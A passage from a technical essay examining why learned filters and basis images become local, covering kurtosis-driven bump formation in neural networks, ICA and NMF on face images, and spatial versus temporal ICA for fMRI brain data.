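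To measure how local a filter w was, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ / (Σᵢ wᵢ²)²

A filter's inverse participation ratio is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/n if n pixels share the weight equally. A wave across all 784 pixels has a ratio of about 0.002. The ratio ignores the position of the pixels, so one also has to look at the filters to see whether the pixels with large weights are connected.

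The network classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of its neurons learned local filters, each a connected blob in one part of the image, and these neurons detected the class with long correlations. The other half detected the class with short correlations, using global filters that combined a few fine waves across the whole image. In networks with more neurons, the blobs together covered the image, much as if the network had been convolutional.

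The blobs were stable only because the output weights were fixed. When Ingrosso and Goldt also trained these weights, local filters appeared early but later developed a wave-like component.

### The Gaussian control

Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images of each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance. This control works like Olshausen and Field's cloudy noise, which kept the correlations of photographs but lost the edges. The same network was slightly less accurate on the Gaussian images, though the paper doesn't give the accuracy. Its neurons again split evenly between long and short correlations, but none became local. All the filters were combinations of waves, and their IPR stayed near zero throughout training.

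Correlations between nearby pixels were the same in both experiments, so they can't explain the blobs. The task didn't require blobs either, since waves worked almost as well.

A simplified model with one neuron helps locate the cause. Leaving out constants and the sum over classes, its filter changes during training as

dw/dt = αCw + βΔT(w, w, w)

Here C is the covariance matrix, and ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the dependence among groups of four pixels that their pairwise correlations do not explain. ΔT is zero for Gaussian data. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the second term, the filter stayed spread out at every gain. They also decomposed ΔT into a sum of simple patterns, similar to the eigenvectors of a matrix. For sharp images, the main patterns were local bumps. Their width increased with the correlation length, as did the width of the learned filter, so the data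 determined the size of the filters in this model.

More surprisingly, the kurtosis of the neurons' outputs fell below zero as the blobs formed, whereas in AlexNet it rose as edges formed. The network learned local filters even though their outputs had lighter tails than a Gaussian, and a sparse code has heavier ones.

### How a bump grows

Lufkin and colleagues explain this result with a single neuron that computes ReLU(w·x). Its target is 1 for images with long correlations and 0 for images with short ones. For simplicity, they treat an image as a row of pixels whose ends join.

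The theory assumes that pixels far apart are almost independent, that shifting an image along the ring does not change its probability (translation invariance), and that an image and its negative are equally likely (sign symmetry). Lufkin and colleagues consider the first two assumptions typical of photographs, and the third roughly true once the mean is subtracted.

Early in training, and for large images, the filter then approximately follows

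(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w, where a = Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)

In this equation τ is the learning rate, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the images with short and long correlations. If every pixel has variance 1, aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's weighted sum w·x over the images with long correlations. The function φ acts on each entry of a separately and gives the pixel's average value over the long-correlation images that turn the neuron on. Training therefore adds most weight to pixels that tend to be bright when the neuron is on. The second term depends only on the covariances and mainly limits the size of the filter.

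Lufkin and colleagues call φ the amplifier. With X for the value of a single pixel and erf for the Gaussian error function, which is S-shaped, it is

φ(a) = E[X · erf(X · a/√(2(1 − a²)))]

If a is small and κ is the excess kurtosis of the pixel, this is close to

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · (a − κa³/6)

Nearby pixels are correlated, so multiplying w by Σ₁ averages each weight with its neighbours. The random starting weights are slightly larger in some places, and the pixels there have a larger a. If κ is negative, φ rises faster than in proportion to a, so those weights outgrow the rest and form a bump. If φ is linear, larger weights have no such advantage, and each wave grows at its own rate because waves are eigenvectors of both covariance matrices. If κ is positive, φ levels off, which limits the growth of the largest weights.

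The amplifier can be calculated for three simple distributions with variance 1. The last column shows how much more growth a pixel with correlation 0.8 gets than one with correlation 0.4.

| Value of a pixel | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.4) | φ(0.8) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | −2 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| Usually 0, but +3 or −3 one time in nine | 6 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.2 |

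The distribution of a single pixel matters because a ReLU neuron turns on or off according to the sign of its weighted sum. A pixel that is always +1 or −1 has the same sign as the sum 67% of the time if their correlation is 0.4 and 91% of the time if it is 0.8, so a stronger correlation makes a large difference. If a pixel is usually zero, its rare values of ±3 are large enough to shift the sum substantially. These values match the sum's sign 90% of the time even at a correlation of 0.4, and almost always at 0.8. Pixels in the middle of a bump then have little advantage over pixels at its edge, and the bump doesn't sharpen.

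### Three kinds of artificial data

Lufkin and colleagues tested this prediction on three kinds of data. The first comes from the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, which produces a chain of values that are each +1 or −1 and tend to match their neighbours. Its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible. The second is Ingrosso and Goldt's transformed Gaussian data, whose excess kurtosis falls from 0 towards −2 as the gain increases. The third keeps the Gaussian dependence between pixels but reshapes each pixel's distribution, so that the excess kurtosis can also be positive.

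The single neuron learned a local filter from the Ising data. It learned waves from transformed Gaussian data with a very small gain and from adjustable data with positive kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues then varied the kurtosis of the transformed Gaussian and adjustable data, training the neuron from 30 random starting points at each setting. The IPR was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and close to zero when it was positive. It followed nearly the same curve for both kinds of data, which suggests that other details of the distributions matter little. The sign of the excess kurtosis predicts whether the filter is local less reliably when the excess kurtosis is near zero, because φ can level off for small a and steepen for large a.

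The equation also predicted where the bump would form. On Ising data, the predicted peak was at the correct pixel in 26 of 28 runs.

Networks with ten neurons behaved similarly. With fixed output weights, they learned sharply local filters when the data's excess kurtosis was −0.93 and slow waves when it was 3.28. The results were less clear-cut when the output weights were also trained. The networks then learned a mix of local filters and slow waves at an excess kurtosis of −1.17, and fast waves at 3.28.

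### Heavy tails without local filters

The kurtosis discussed so far is that of single pixels. Researchers more often measure the kurtosis of a filter's output, because ICA and sparse coding are used to find heavy-tailed outputs. Lufkin and colleagues prove that an output can have extremely heavy tails even if the filter is not local.

Their counterexample uses elliptical distributions, in which every image has the form

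x = RΛu

The vector u points in a random direction, Λ sets the covariance, and R is a random number that scales the whole image, much like contrast. Gaussian data have this form, as do data from the multivariate Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. Since all pixels share R, even distant ones can depend on each other, so the assumption of weak dependence may fail.

In elliptical data, the outputs of all filters have distributions of the same shape and differ only in scale. The neuron's average output for images with long correlations is therefore c√(wᵀΣ₁w), where the number c contains everything about the tails. Training can only come to rest where

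c · Σ₁w/√(wᵀΣ₁w) = ½(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

Consider a wave that Σ₀ multiplies by λ₀ and Σ₁ by λ₁. It can be part of w only if

λ₀/λ₁ = 2c/√(wᵀΣ₁w) − 1

The right side is the same for all waves, but the left side depends on the frequency, so only one frequency can remain and the filter is a single wave. Heavier tails change c, which rescales the filter but can't make it local. The proof requires that no two frequencies have the same ratio λ₀/λ₁, which Lufkin and colleagues say seems always to hold in practice.

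They checked the result on 40-pixel images from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which every filter's output has infinite kurtosis. The learned filter was close to a single sine wave, with a relative error of 9.77%. For two other elliptical distributions, the errors were 3.75% and 4.14%.

High kurtosis is thus not sufficient for local filters. ICA would not find local filters in elliptical data either, because after whitening such data look the same in every direction, as Gaussian data do, so the objective has the same value for a wave and an edge. Real photographs are not elliptical, but their variation in contrast has a similar effect. High kurtosis alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature is local, which also matters for ICA on language models.

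### When correlations are enough

Whether locality requires non-Gaussian data depends on the task. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures which input pixels affect a given output pixel in image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. On CIFAR10, a collection of small, varied photographs, each output pixel depended mostly on nearby input pixels. This was true of a convolutional network and also of a transformer, in which every part of the image can influence every other part.

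Pairwise correlations are enough to produce this pattern. The best linear method for removing noise of variance σ² splits the image into principal components and multiplies each by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the component's variance. On the ring of four pixels from the previous section, with σ² = 1, the cleaned value of a pixel is 0.46 times its noisy value, plus 0.10 times each neighbour and 0.02 times the opposite pixel. Each principal component covers the whole ring, but combining them gives a local filter, as in ZCA.

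On CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred faces, the pattern was no longer local. For example, a pixel near one eye depended on a structured region that reflected correlations across the eyes. Lukoianov and colleagues also added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR10 image and trained a new convolutional network, and a W-shaped pattern of dependence appeared. This is strong evidence that the data determined the shape, since only the images had changed.

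The results are compatible with the Gaussian control because the two tasks have different requirements. A denoiser has to estimate every pixel, and in varied photographs the most informative pixels are nearby. Ingrosso and Goldt's neurons could learn any pattern that helped separate the classes, and for Gaussian images waves did this well.

### Consequences for sparse dictionaries

A network can learn local filters without a reward for sparsity, so finding them doesn't show that sparsity caused them. Whether the filters are local depends on the learning method as well as the data. Lufkin and colleagues also ran ICA on their adjustable data, with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, and obtained local filters. Their networks had learned waves from data with an excess kurtosis of 3.28. ICA can use any departure from a Gaussian, whereas the networks needed pixels with light tails to learn local filters.

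This difference limits what the theory can explain about photographs. The pixel values in Bell and Sejnowski's ZCA-whitened patches had heavy tails. The single-neuron rule would predict waves from such data, but ICA learned edges. The theory therefore describes one way local filters can arise, but probably not how they arise in sparse coding. The bumps it predicts also have no orientation, unlike the edges ICA learned.

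It is unclear how often networks outside these experiments learn local filters without help. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify ordinary images do not, unless researchers prune their weights or use special penalties. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports a similar result for sound, where the input weights remained spread over the frequency channels without a penalty. A sparsity penalty removed most of the weights and concentrated the rest in broad, overlapping bands. As in sparse PCA, this penalty applied to the input weights, whereas SAEs penalize the code, so the result is only weak evidence about SAEs.

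The theory doesn't apply directly to SAEs either, because it relies on inputs that have neighbours, and activation channels have none. But it does describe features that a network might contain before anyone trains a dictionary on it. Half of the neurons in Ingrosso and Goldt's network were local and half were global, so an SAE trained on that hidden layer should find both blobs and waves. If it found only blobs, the SAE itself would be biased towards local features.

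## Face images analysed along two axes

In the experiments described so far, the pixels were the variables and the images were the samples. Bartlett and colleagues applied the same ICA algorithm to one set of face photographs, using both this arrangement and its transpose. One arrangement produced small patches of the face, and the other produced whole faces.

### One collection, two factorizations

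Bartlett and colleagues chose one frontal photograph of each of 425 people from FERET, a database for testing face recognition. Half had a neutral expression and half a different one. They used the known positions of the eyes and mouth to centre, crop and scale each face, so the left eye falls on roughly the same pixels in every image. Each final image had 60×50 pixels, or 3,000 in total.

In Architecture I, the images are the variables and the pixels are the samples, so the data matrix X has 425 rows and 3,000 columns. In Architecture II, the pixels are the variables, and the matrix is Xᵀ. ICA splits either matrix into a product AS and makes the rows of S as independent as possible. *Face Modeling by Information Maximization*, a later account of the experiments, explains that A and S swap roles between the two architectures. It is therefore clearer to call the picture-shaped patterns "basis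 images" in both cases, and the weights that rebuild one face from them its "face code".

| | Architecture I: X = AS | Architecture II: Xᵀ = AS |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 425 images | 3,000 pixels |
| Samples | 3,000 pixels | 425 images |
| Basis images | Rows of S | Columns of A |
| Face codes | Rows of A | Columns of S |
| What ICA makes independent | Basis images, across pixels | Entries of the face code, across faces |

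Architecture I would have produced 425 components, too many for the computer's memory. Bartlett and colleagues therefore reduced the data to 200 principal components, which kept over 98% of the variance, and did the same for Architecture II. Let P be the 3,000×200 matrix of principal components and R the 425×200 matrix of their weights in each face. ICA then learns a 200×200 matrix, W₁ or W₂:

Architecture I: X ≈ RPᵀ = (RW₁⁻¹)(W₁Pᵀ)

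Architecture II: Xᵀ ≈ PRᵀ = (PW₂⁻¹)(W₂Rᵀ)

In each line, ICA makes the second bracket independent. The learned matrix cancels out of the product, so both architectures produce identical approximations of the faces. Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006), in *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques for appearance-based object recognition*, describe the difference between the architectures as a simple choice of where to impose independence.

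### Local images with dense codes, global images with sparse codes

The basis images of Architecture I were local. Most of their pixels were close to zero, and the rest were grouped in one region that often resembled a facial feature. The basis images of Architecture II covered the whole face and looked more like real faces than PCA's did.

The face codes had the opposite pattern. Bartlett and colleagues used excess kurtosis to measure how sparse they were.

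| Method | Basis images | Excess kurtosis of the face codes |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Global | 0.28 |
| Architecture I | Local | 1.25 |
| Architecture II | Global, face-like | 102.9 |

Local basis images therefore had dense codes, and global ones had sparse codes. This makes sense for photographs of faces. Everyone has a nose in about the same place, so a patch that covers the nose needs some weight in nearly every face. A pattern shaped like a whole face can have a large weight for a few people who look alike and almost none for everyone else.

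Bartlett and colleagues give two reasons for the local patches. First, their version of ICA assumes sparse sources, and in Architecture I the sources are the basis images, so each should have only a few pixels with large values. Second, ICA groups pixels that vary similarly across the 425 faces, and these are mostly neighbours. The smoothness of faces therefore explains why the patches are connected, while their small size results from the axis along which ICA maximises independence.

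Another method, local feature analysis, supports the first half of that conclusion. Bartlett and colleagues describe it as whitening the principal components and then rotating them to match pixel positions, much like ZCA. It also gives local basis images for faces, although it uses only pairwise correlations.

Architecture II is harder to reconcile with the work on natural scenes. Bell and Sejnowski also treated pixels as variables and used an algorithm of the same family, but they obtained short edges. The data probably explain part of the difference. Bell and Sejnowski cut patches from random positions, so an edge could appear anywhere, whereas the face photographs all show the same object in the same place. Another reason is that Bell and Sejnowski's filters were local but their atoms were not, and the basis images of Architecture II are atoms.

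The distinction between filters and atoms matters less in Architecture I. The basis images are approximately orthogonal, so once they are scaled to unit length, one can compute a face code by multiplying the photograph by each of them. The same local images then serve as both filters and atoms.

### The number of faces and components

Architecture II had to estimate 200×200 weights from only 425 faces, which Bartlett and colleagues call a bare minimum. With so few samples, ICA can find a sparse code even in noise. After whitening, each face is a point in 200 dimensions, and its squared distance from the centre is 200 on average. Suppose a filter points straight at one typical face. Its output for that face is √200, or about 14.1. Since the output has variance 1 across the collection, its squares add up to 425, and this single face contributes 200 of that. If the outputs for the other faces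 are roughly Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is

200²/425 + 0.8 − 3 ≈ 92

where 0.8 is the contribution of the other 424 faces. Gaussian noise would give the same number. Keeping 200 filters uncorrelated with one another lowers the average, because they cannot all point straight at a face. But if the value of 102.9 comes from the training faces, a large part of it may be due to the small sample.

The same effect could make the basis images look more face-like, because the atom that belongs to such a filter is the chosen face minus the average face. Bartlett and colleagues interpret the basis images more favourably, as averages of clusters of similar faces. The two interpretations are similar, since with 425 people and 200 components there are only about two people per component.

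Architecture I had 3,000 samples for the same number of weights, but its result depended on the number of components. When Bartlett and colleagues raised this from 20 to 200 in steps of 20, the basis images became more local. As a rough guide, if the basis images divided the face without overlap, each would cover 150 pixels with 20 components and 15 with 200. The first 20 principal components are also mostly smooth patterns across the whole face, which do not combine into a small patch. The size of the patches is therefore partly the analyst's choice, as it was for Brito and Gerstner, whose networks learned more local patterns when they had more neurons.

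### What recognition rates measure

Bartlett and colleagues tested the face codes by recognizing people in new photographs. They computed the code of each new photograph and picked the training face whose code had the smallest angle to it. To check that their results did not depend on having too few faces, they repeated the test with 85 components. The percentages of correct answers were:

| New photographs | Number | PCA | Architecture I | Architecture II | Architecture I, selected components |
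|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day, different expression | 421 | 85 | 87 | 85 | 86 |
| Different day, same expression | 45 | 56 | 62 | 76 | 78 |
| Different day, different expression | 43 | 44 | 58 | 56 | 65 |

For the last column, they kept only the components that best separated the people in the other photographs. This helped Architecture I considerably but made little difference to PCA or Architecture II.

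Both architectures did significantly better than PCA on photographs from a different day, but the test sets were small. On the second set, Architecture II scored 76% and Architecture I scored 62%, a difference of about six photographs. With 200 components, there was no significant difference between the two architectures.

The two architectures' codes contain different information about which faces are alike, even though they rebuild the same images. With 200 components, the architectures tended to fail on the same photographs, but in 62 shared errors they chose the same wrong person only once. Combining their similarity scores, after selecting components, raised accuracy to 91.0%, 88.9% and 81.0% on the three sets.

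This has a simpler explanation than local and global features. An ICA algorithm that keeps its outputs exactly uncorrelated only rotates whitened data, and rotation changes no distances or angles. Vicente and colleagues point out that a classifier that depends only on distances or angles therefore performs equally well before and after the rotation. If it used all components, it would give the same answers for local patches as for any rotated version of them.

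The two architectures still differ because they whiten different things. Architecture II rotates the whitened face codes Rᵀ. Architecture I rotates the principal components Pᵀ, whose rows already have equal length, so its face codes are a rotation of the ordinary PCA codes R. Architecture I's recognition rates should therefore resemble those of PCA, and Architecture II's should resemble those of whitened PCA.

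Yang, Zhang and Yang (2007), in *Constructing PCA Baseline Algorithms to Reevaluate ICA-Based Face-Recognition Performance*, compared two ICA architectures with PCA baselines on three face databases. The baseline for Architecture I was PCA after subtracting each image's own mean brightness, and the baseline for Architecture II was whitened PCA. They found no significant difference in recognition performance between either architecture and its baseline, although the ICA basis images were again local for Architecture I and holistic for Architecture II.

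The argument doesn't fully hold for Bartlett and colleagues' own results, because their algorithm, Infomax, doesn't strictly force its outputs to be uncorrelated. Vicente and colleagues found that it sometimes performed differently from whitened PCA, especially with very few or very many components. This may be why Architecture I did better than PCA in the table. Selecting components also breaks the equivalence, because dropping one coordinate has a different effect after a rotation. Architecture I's improvement from 62% to 78% is therefore better evidence for the value of local features than any comparison that uses all components. For example, if a few patches mostly record expression, one can discard them and keep the rest of the face.

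### Identity and facial actions

In *Recognizing faces with PCA and ICA* (2003), Draper, Baek and colleagues compared the architectures on a larger FERET collection with 1,196 people. They trained on 500 randomly chosen photographs, again with 200 components. Architecture II correctly identified 64.3% of the test photographs, compared with 57.3% for PCA with its best distance measure and 50.6% for Architecture I. The ranking was the same for ten random training sets.

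Draper and colleagues concluded that identity is a holistic property, which global features capture better. They note that this contradicts Lee and Seung, who popularized non-negative matrix factorization and claimed that local features are better for recognizing faces. But Draper and colleagues' results also fit the explanation based on whitening. The following table lists what they call PCA with the Mahalanobis distance as whitened PCA with Euclidean distance.

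| Face code | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| Architecture I | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Whitened PCA | 56.2% | Not reported |
| Architecture II | 55.3% | 64.3% |

Architecture I scores almost the same as PCA, and with Euclidean distance Architecture II scores almost the same as whitened PCA. Yang and colleagues tested the combination missing from the table and found no significant difference from Architecture II. The largest gap between the architectures was on photographs with different lighting, where Architecture II scored 51.0% and Architecture I scored 5.7%. Whitening raised PCA's score on these photographs from 4.6% to 39.7%, probably because lighting accounts for some of the components with the most variance, and whitening reduces their influence. The identity results are thus weak evidence that global features are better, since PCA's basis images are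 global in both rows of the table.

The second task was to recognize facial actions, small movements that each correspond roughly to one muscle, such as raising part of the eyebrow. Draper and colleagues expected local features to do better because the movements are local. They used images of the upper halves of 20 people's faces and subtracted a neutral photograph of the same person, leaving little more than the movement. The classifier chose among six actions, using up to 110 components ranked by how well they separated the actions.

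| Face code | Facial actions recognized |
|---|---|
| Architecture I | 88.1% |
| PCA, Euclidean distance | 85.0% |
| PCA, city-block distance | 79.0% |
| Architecture II | 75.9% |
| Whitened PCA, Euclidean distance | 58.5% |

Architecture I came first, although the paper's abstract names Architecture II, apparently by mistake. Its lead of 12 percentage points over Architecture II again combines the effects of local features and whitening, and whitening greatly reduced PCA's score on this task. Unwhitened PCA is the fairer comparison, and Architecture I led it by about three points. Architecture I was ahead in three of the four groups of people and slightly behind in the fourth.

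*Face Modeling by Information Maximization* reports that Architecture I had an advantage on facial actions only after components were selected. This is expected from the rotation argument. Local features seem to help somewhat when the task is local and the classifier can ignore the rest of the face, but a good score with all components does little to show whether the features are local.

### Non-negative matrix factorization and the size of parts

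ICA in Architecture I gives local basis images with dense codes. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which Spratling tested on the bars benchmark, can give both local basis images and sparse codes. Like Architecture II, it treats pixels as variables. In 1999 Lee and Seung applied NMF to the CBCL face collection and obtained basis images of mouths, noses, eyes and other parts. They argued that NMF finds parts because, without negative numbers, it can only add patterns together. PCA can also subtract, so it can build a face from large patterns that partly cancel.

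Hoyer (2004) reproduced this result in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, but also confirmed a later finding that NMF gives global basis images on another collection, ORL. Researchers mainly attributed the difference to the ORL faces being less well aligned. If noses fall on different pixels in different photographs, a single local patch cannot match all of them.

Banning negative numbers is not always enough to produce parts even when the images are perfectly aligned. Take images of four pixels again, with brightness a in the left half and b in the right half. The local basis images (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) can rebuild any such image. But suppose neither half is ever more than twice as bright as the other. Then two global basis images work just as well:

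(a, a, b, b) = (2a − b)/3 · (2, 2, 1, 1) + (2b − a)/3 · (1, 1, 2, 2)

Both weights are non-negative, so NMF does not favour the local pair. If the collection also includes images with one dark half, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), representing them requires a negative second weight, so NMF can no longer use the global pair.

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2004) proves that the NMF solution is unique if some of the data lie in the right places on the boundary of the region where no value is negative. Artificial image collections meet this condition if each part has its own pixels and the parts appear in all combinations. Photographs of faces don't fit this description well, because parts such as the nose appear in every face. NMF's success on CBCL was therefore not guaranteed, and its failure on ORL is less surprising.

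Hoyer's remedy was to let the analyst fix how sparse the basis images or the codes should be. For a list x of n numbers, he defines

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

A list's sparseness is 1 if only one of its numbers is nonzero and 0 if all have the same absolute value. The local pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) has a sparseness of 0.59, and the global pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. At each step, the algorithm slightly reduces the reconstruction error, then replaces each constrained list (a basis image or a component's weights across the faces) with the nearest non-negative list that has the required sparseness.

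With this constraint, NMF found parts in the ORL faces too. The basis images changed from global to local as Hoyer raised their sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75. However, this setting largely determines the size of the parts. In a large image, a pattern spread evenly over a fraction f of the pixels has a sparseness of about 1 − √f, so a setting of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the pixels and 0.75 to about 6%. As with other penalties on pixels, the small size of the parts in ORL is therefore weak evidence about faces.

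On the CBCL faces, Hoyer could produce either kind of basis image:

| Constraint | Basis images |
|---|---|
| Sparseness of basis images 0.8 | Local, similar to standard NMF |
| Sparseness of basis images 0.2 | Global |
| Sparseness of codes 0.8, basis images free | Global |

The first and last rows match the two architectures of Bartlett and colleagues. Sparseness across pixels gave local basis images, and sparseness across faces gave global ones. Hoyer points out that transposing the data matrix swaps the two constraints, so the experimenter must choose between them. He gives the example of a doctor who studies which symptoms occur together. Most diseases are rare, but each can cause many symptoms, so it makes sense to require sparse codes and leave the patterns of symptoms unconstrained.

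Sparse codes gave global faces because they left few basis images to represent each face. If a basis image has equal weight in a few faces and none in the others, a sparseness of 0.8 means that it appears in about 4% of them. With 50 basis images, each face would then have two on average, and those two would have to represent the whole face. Hoyer compares the result to vector quantization, which represents each face by a single prototype.

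Sparse codes had a different effect on patches of natural images than on faces. Standard NMF gave round blobs for the patches, but when Hoyer set the sparseness of the codes to 0.85 and left the basis images unconstrained, the basis images became short, oriented edges and lines. A patch of a natural scene may contain little more than one edge, so a small pattern can account for much of it, whereas a face photograph always contains a whole face. In both cases the constraint on the codes did not fix the size of the basis images, so these results are better evidence about the images than the parts Hoyer obtained from ORL.

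## Brain scans: independence across space or across time

Neuroscientists face the same choice of axis when they analyse functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active, in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and repeats the measurement every few seconds or faster. The result is a table of time points by voxels. Spatial ICA makes brain maps independent across voxels, as Architecture I did with face images, while temporal ICA makes time courses independent across scans, as Architecture II did with face codes.

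### One recording, two factorizations

McKeown, Makeig and colleagues (1998), in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components*, applied ICA to recordings with 144 time points and between 5,000 and 25,000 voxels. With 20,000 voxels, the two factorizations have these sizes:

Spatial ICA: X = AS, or (144×20,000) = (144×144)(144×20,000)

Temporal ICA: Xᵀ = AS, or (20,000×144) = (20,000×20,000)(20,000×144)

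| | Spatial ICA | Temporal ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 144 time points | 20,000 voxels |
| Samples | 20,000 voxels | 144 time points |
| Atoms (columns of A) | Time courses | Brain maps |
| Codes (rows of S) | Brain maps | Time courses |
| Weights in A | 20,736 | 400 million |

Independent maps can overlap. Two on/off maps that each cover 10% of the voxels are independent when they share 1% of all voxels, the overlap expected by chance. Likewise, two tasks that are each on half the time are independent if both are on a quarter of the time.

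Spatial ICA became the default largely because of the matrix sizes. Nobody can estimate 400 million weights from 144 samples. Analysts can reduce the data with PCA first, but for temporal ICA this seemed to require a covariance matrix of 20,000×20,000 entries. Bordier, Dojat and Lafaye de Micheaux (2010), in *Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis for fMRI data sets*, avoid that matrix with a standard result from linear algebra. If g is an eigenvector of the small matrix XXᵀ with eigenvalue d², then

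XᵀX(Xᵀg) = Xᵀ(XXᵀg) = d²(Xᵀg)

so Xᵀg is an eigenvector of the large matrix XᵀX. One can therefore compute all the useful principal components from a 144×144 matrix.

The shortcut doesn't add samples, however. If an analyst keeps 20 components, both versions estimate 400 weights, spatial ICA from 20,000 voxels and temporal ICA from 144 time points. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, so spatial ICA's advantage is smaller than it would be with 20,000 independent samples.

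The algorithm was also poorly suited to temporal ICA. In many experiments, the task is on for about half the time. As in the bars benchmark, the excess kurtosis of an on/off signal depends on how often it is on, and at half the time it is −2. McKeown and colleagues used Infomax, which in its standard form assumes heavy-tailed signals, with positive excess kurtosis. *ICA of Functional MRI Data* (Calhoun, Adali and colleagues, 2003) gives this mismatch as the main reason Infomax failed to separate the pulse from task activity in temporal mode. The popularity of spatial ICA is thus weak evidence that the brain works with spatially independent maps.

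### How local the maps are

McKeown and colleagues assumed spatial independence because they expected the areas that a task activates to be unrelated to the areas affected by head movements, the pulse or scanner noise. They recorded four volunteers in eight six-minute sessions, in which a mental task alternated with a control task every 40 seconds. In the Stroop task, for example, volunteers saw the name of one colour printed in another and named the colour of the print.

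ICA returned 144 components per session. In every session, exactly one of them closely followed the task, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.94. That component's map usually consisted of several separate patches, so it was sparse but not local. The maps of different components overlapped, and the average voxel was active in about three of them.

To test spatial ICA, McKeown and colleagues added an artificial signal to a few small areas of a real recording. The matching component included every voxel they had changed and only two others. This shows that spatial ICA can find the correct extent of a small pattern, but not of a large one. They warn that their algorithm favours sparse maps and might split a process that covers much of the brain into several components with similar time courses.

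Spatial ICA can only split an area this way, however large the area is, if its voxels' time courses differ at least slightly. A voxel's value in a map is a weighted sum of its own measurements over time, with the same weights for every voxel, so two voxels with identical time courses get the same value in every map. Real areas are noisy and differ in how quickly their blood flow responds, so splitting is possible.

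The way researchers display maps can also make them look more local than they are. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (2009), Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues reanalysed recordings of people looking at faces, houses, shoes and other categories of image. Earlier work had found that each category produced a distributed pattern in the same part of the brain. On the original recordings, ICA found one component for looking at images, without separating the categories. Daubechies and colleagues then joined the blocks for each category and ran ICA on each category separately.

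| Method | Category identified, all voxels | Without the most responsive voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 96% | 94% |
| Infomax | 89% | 80% |
| FastICA | 82% | 73% |

The last column leaves out the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. The weaker parts of the maps therefore carried much of the information. Showing only the strongest voxels, as is usual, would have removed more than 60% of the voxels in these weaker regions, and identification became much less accurate without them.

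### Two tasks that are related in space or time

In *Spatial and temporal independent component analysis of functional MRI data* (2001), Calhoun, Adali and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of axis matters. They designed four visual experiments, each meant to produce two known patterns of brain activity. Depending on the experiment, the two patterns were related in space, in time, in both or in neither. Six people took part, and the researchers used a regression analysis based on the known timing of the displays to check whether the expected signals were present.

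| How the two patterns were related | Spatial ICA | Temporal ICA |
|---|---|---|
| In space only | Failed | Worked |
| In time only | Worked | Failed |
| In both | Failed | Failed |
| In neither | Worked | Worked |

This is good evidence that both versions of ICA depend on their assumptions, because the experimenters controlled the relation between the patterns. The failures would be hard to notice in practice. ICA still returned components when it failed, but they were unrelated to the two patterns the displays had produced. Someone studying a brain at rest has no task to compare the components with.

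### Networks that share a region

Brain networks at rest may well be related in space, since one region can belong to several networks. Smith, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Temporally-independent functional modes of spontaneous brain activity*, point out that the average correlation between two regions means less when one of them belongs to more than one network. They used temporal ICA, which looks for independence across time rather than space, with a faster scanning method that provided more time points.

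Several of the components that Smith and colleagues found divided the default-mode network, a set of regions usually more active at rest than during demanding tasks. The resulting networks overlapped in space, but each had its own pattern of correlations with other regions. Smith and colleagues report that their networks were generally quite different from those in earlier resting-state studies, and suggest that the new ones may be easier to interpret biologically.

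A small example shows why spatial ICA has difficulty with such networks. Let regions P, Q and R each contain 2% of the brain's voxels. One network covers P and Q, the other covers Q and R, and their time courses are independent with equal variance. The two maps share 2% of the voxels, although independent maps of this size would share only 0.16%, so their correlation across the brain is 0.48. Temporal ICA can recover both networks if their time courses are non-Gaussian and the recording is long enough. A spatial ICA algorithm that keeps its maps uncorrelated can't return both. The closest uncorrelated maps are:

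| | P | Q | R | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True map 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True map 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated map 1 | 1 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated map 2 | −0.26 | 0.74 | 1 | 0 |

Each new map shows a region with negative activity that isn't part of the true network. The time courses of the new maps also have a correlation of 0.48, so the maps are now correlated in time instead of in space. *Decomposition of spontaneous brain activity into distinct fMRI co-activation patterns* (2013) reports a similar result in real recordings. The spatial ICA maps typically covered small areas and were only weakly correlated in space, but their time courses could be considerably correlated. The paper concludes that such maps divide the brain into areas and do not show its distinct states of connectivity.

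Xu, Calhoun and colleagues (2015) report in *Functional Network Overlap as Revealed by fMRI Using sICA* that several studies using spatial ICA also found extensive overlap between networks. But temporal ICA does not constrain how the maps relate to each other, so the overlap Smith and colleagues found with it is better evidence about the brain than a lack of overlap in spatial ICA would be. That evidence still depends on the assumption that networks fluctuate independently over time.

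### Using both axes

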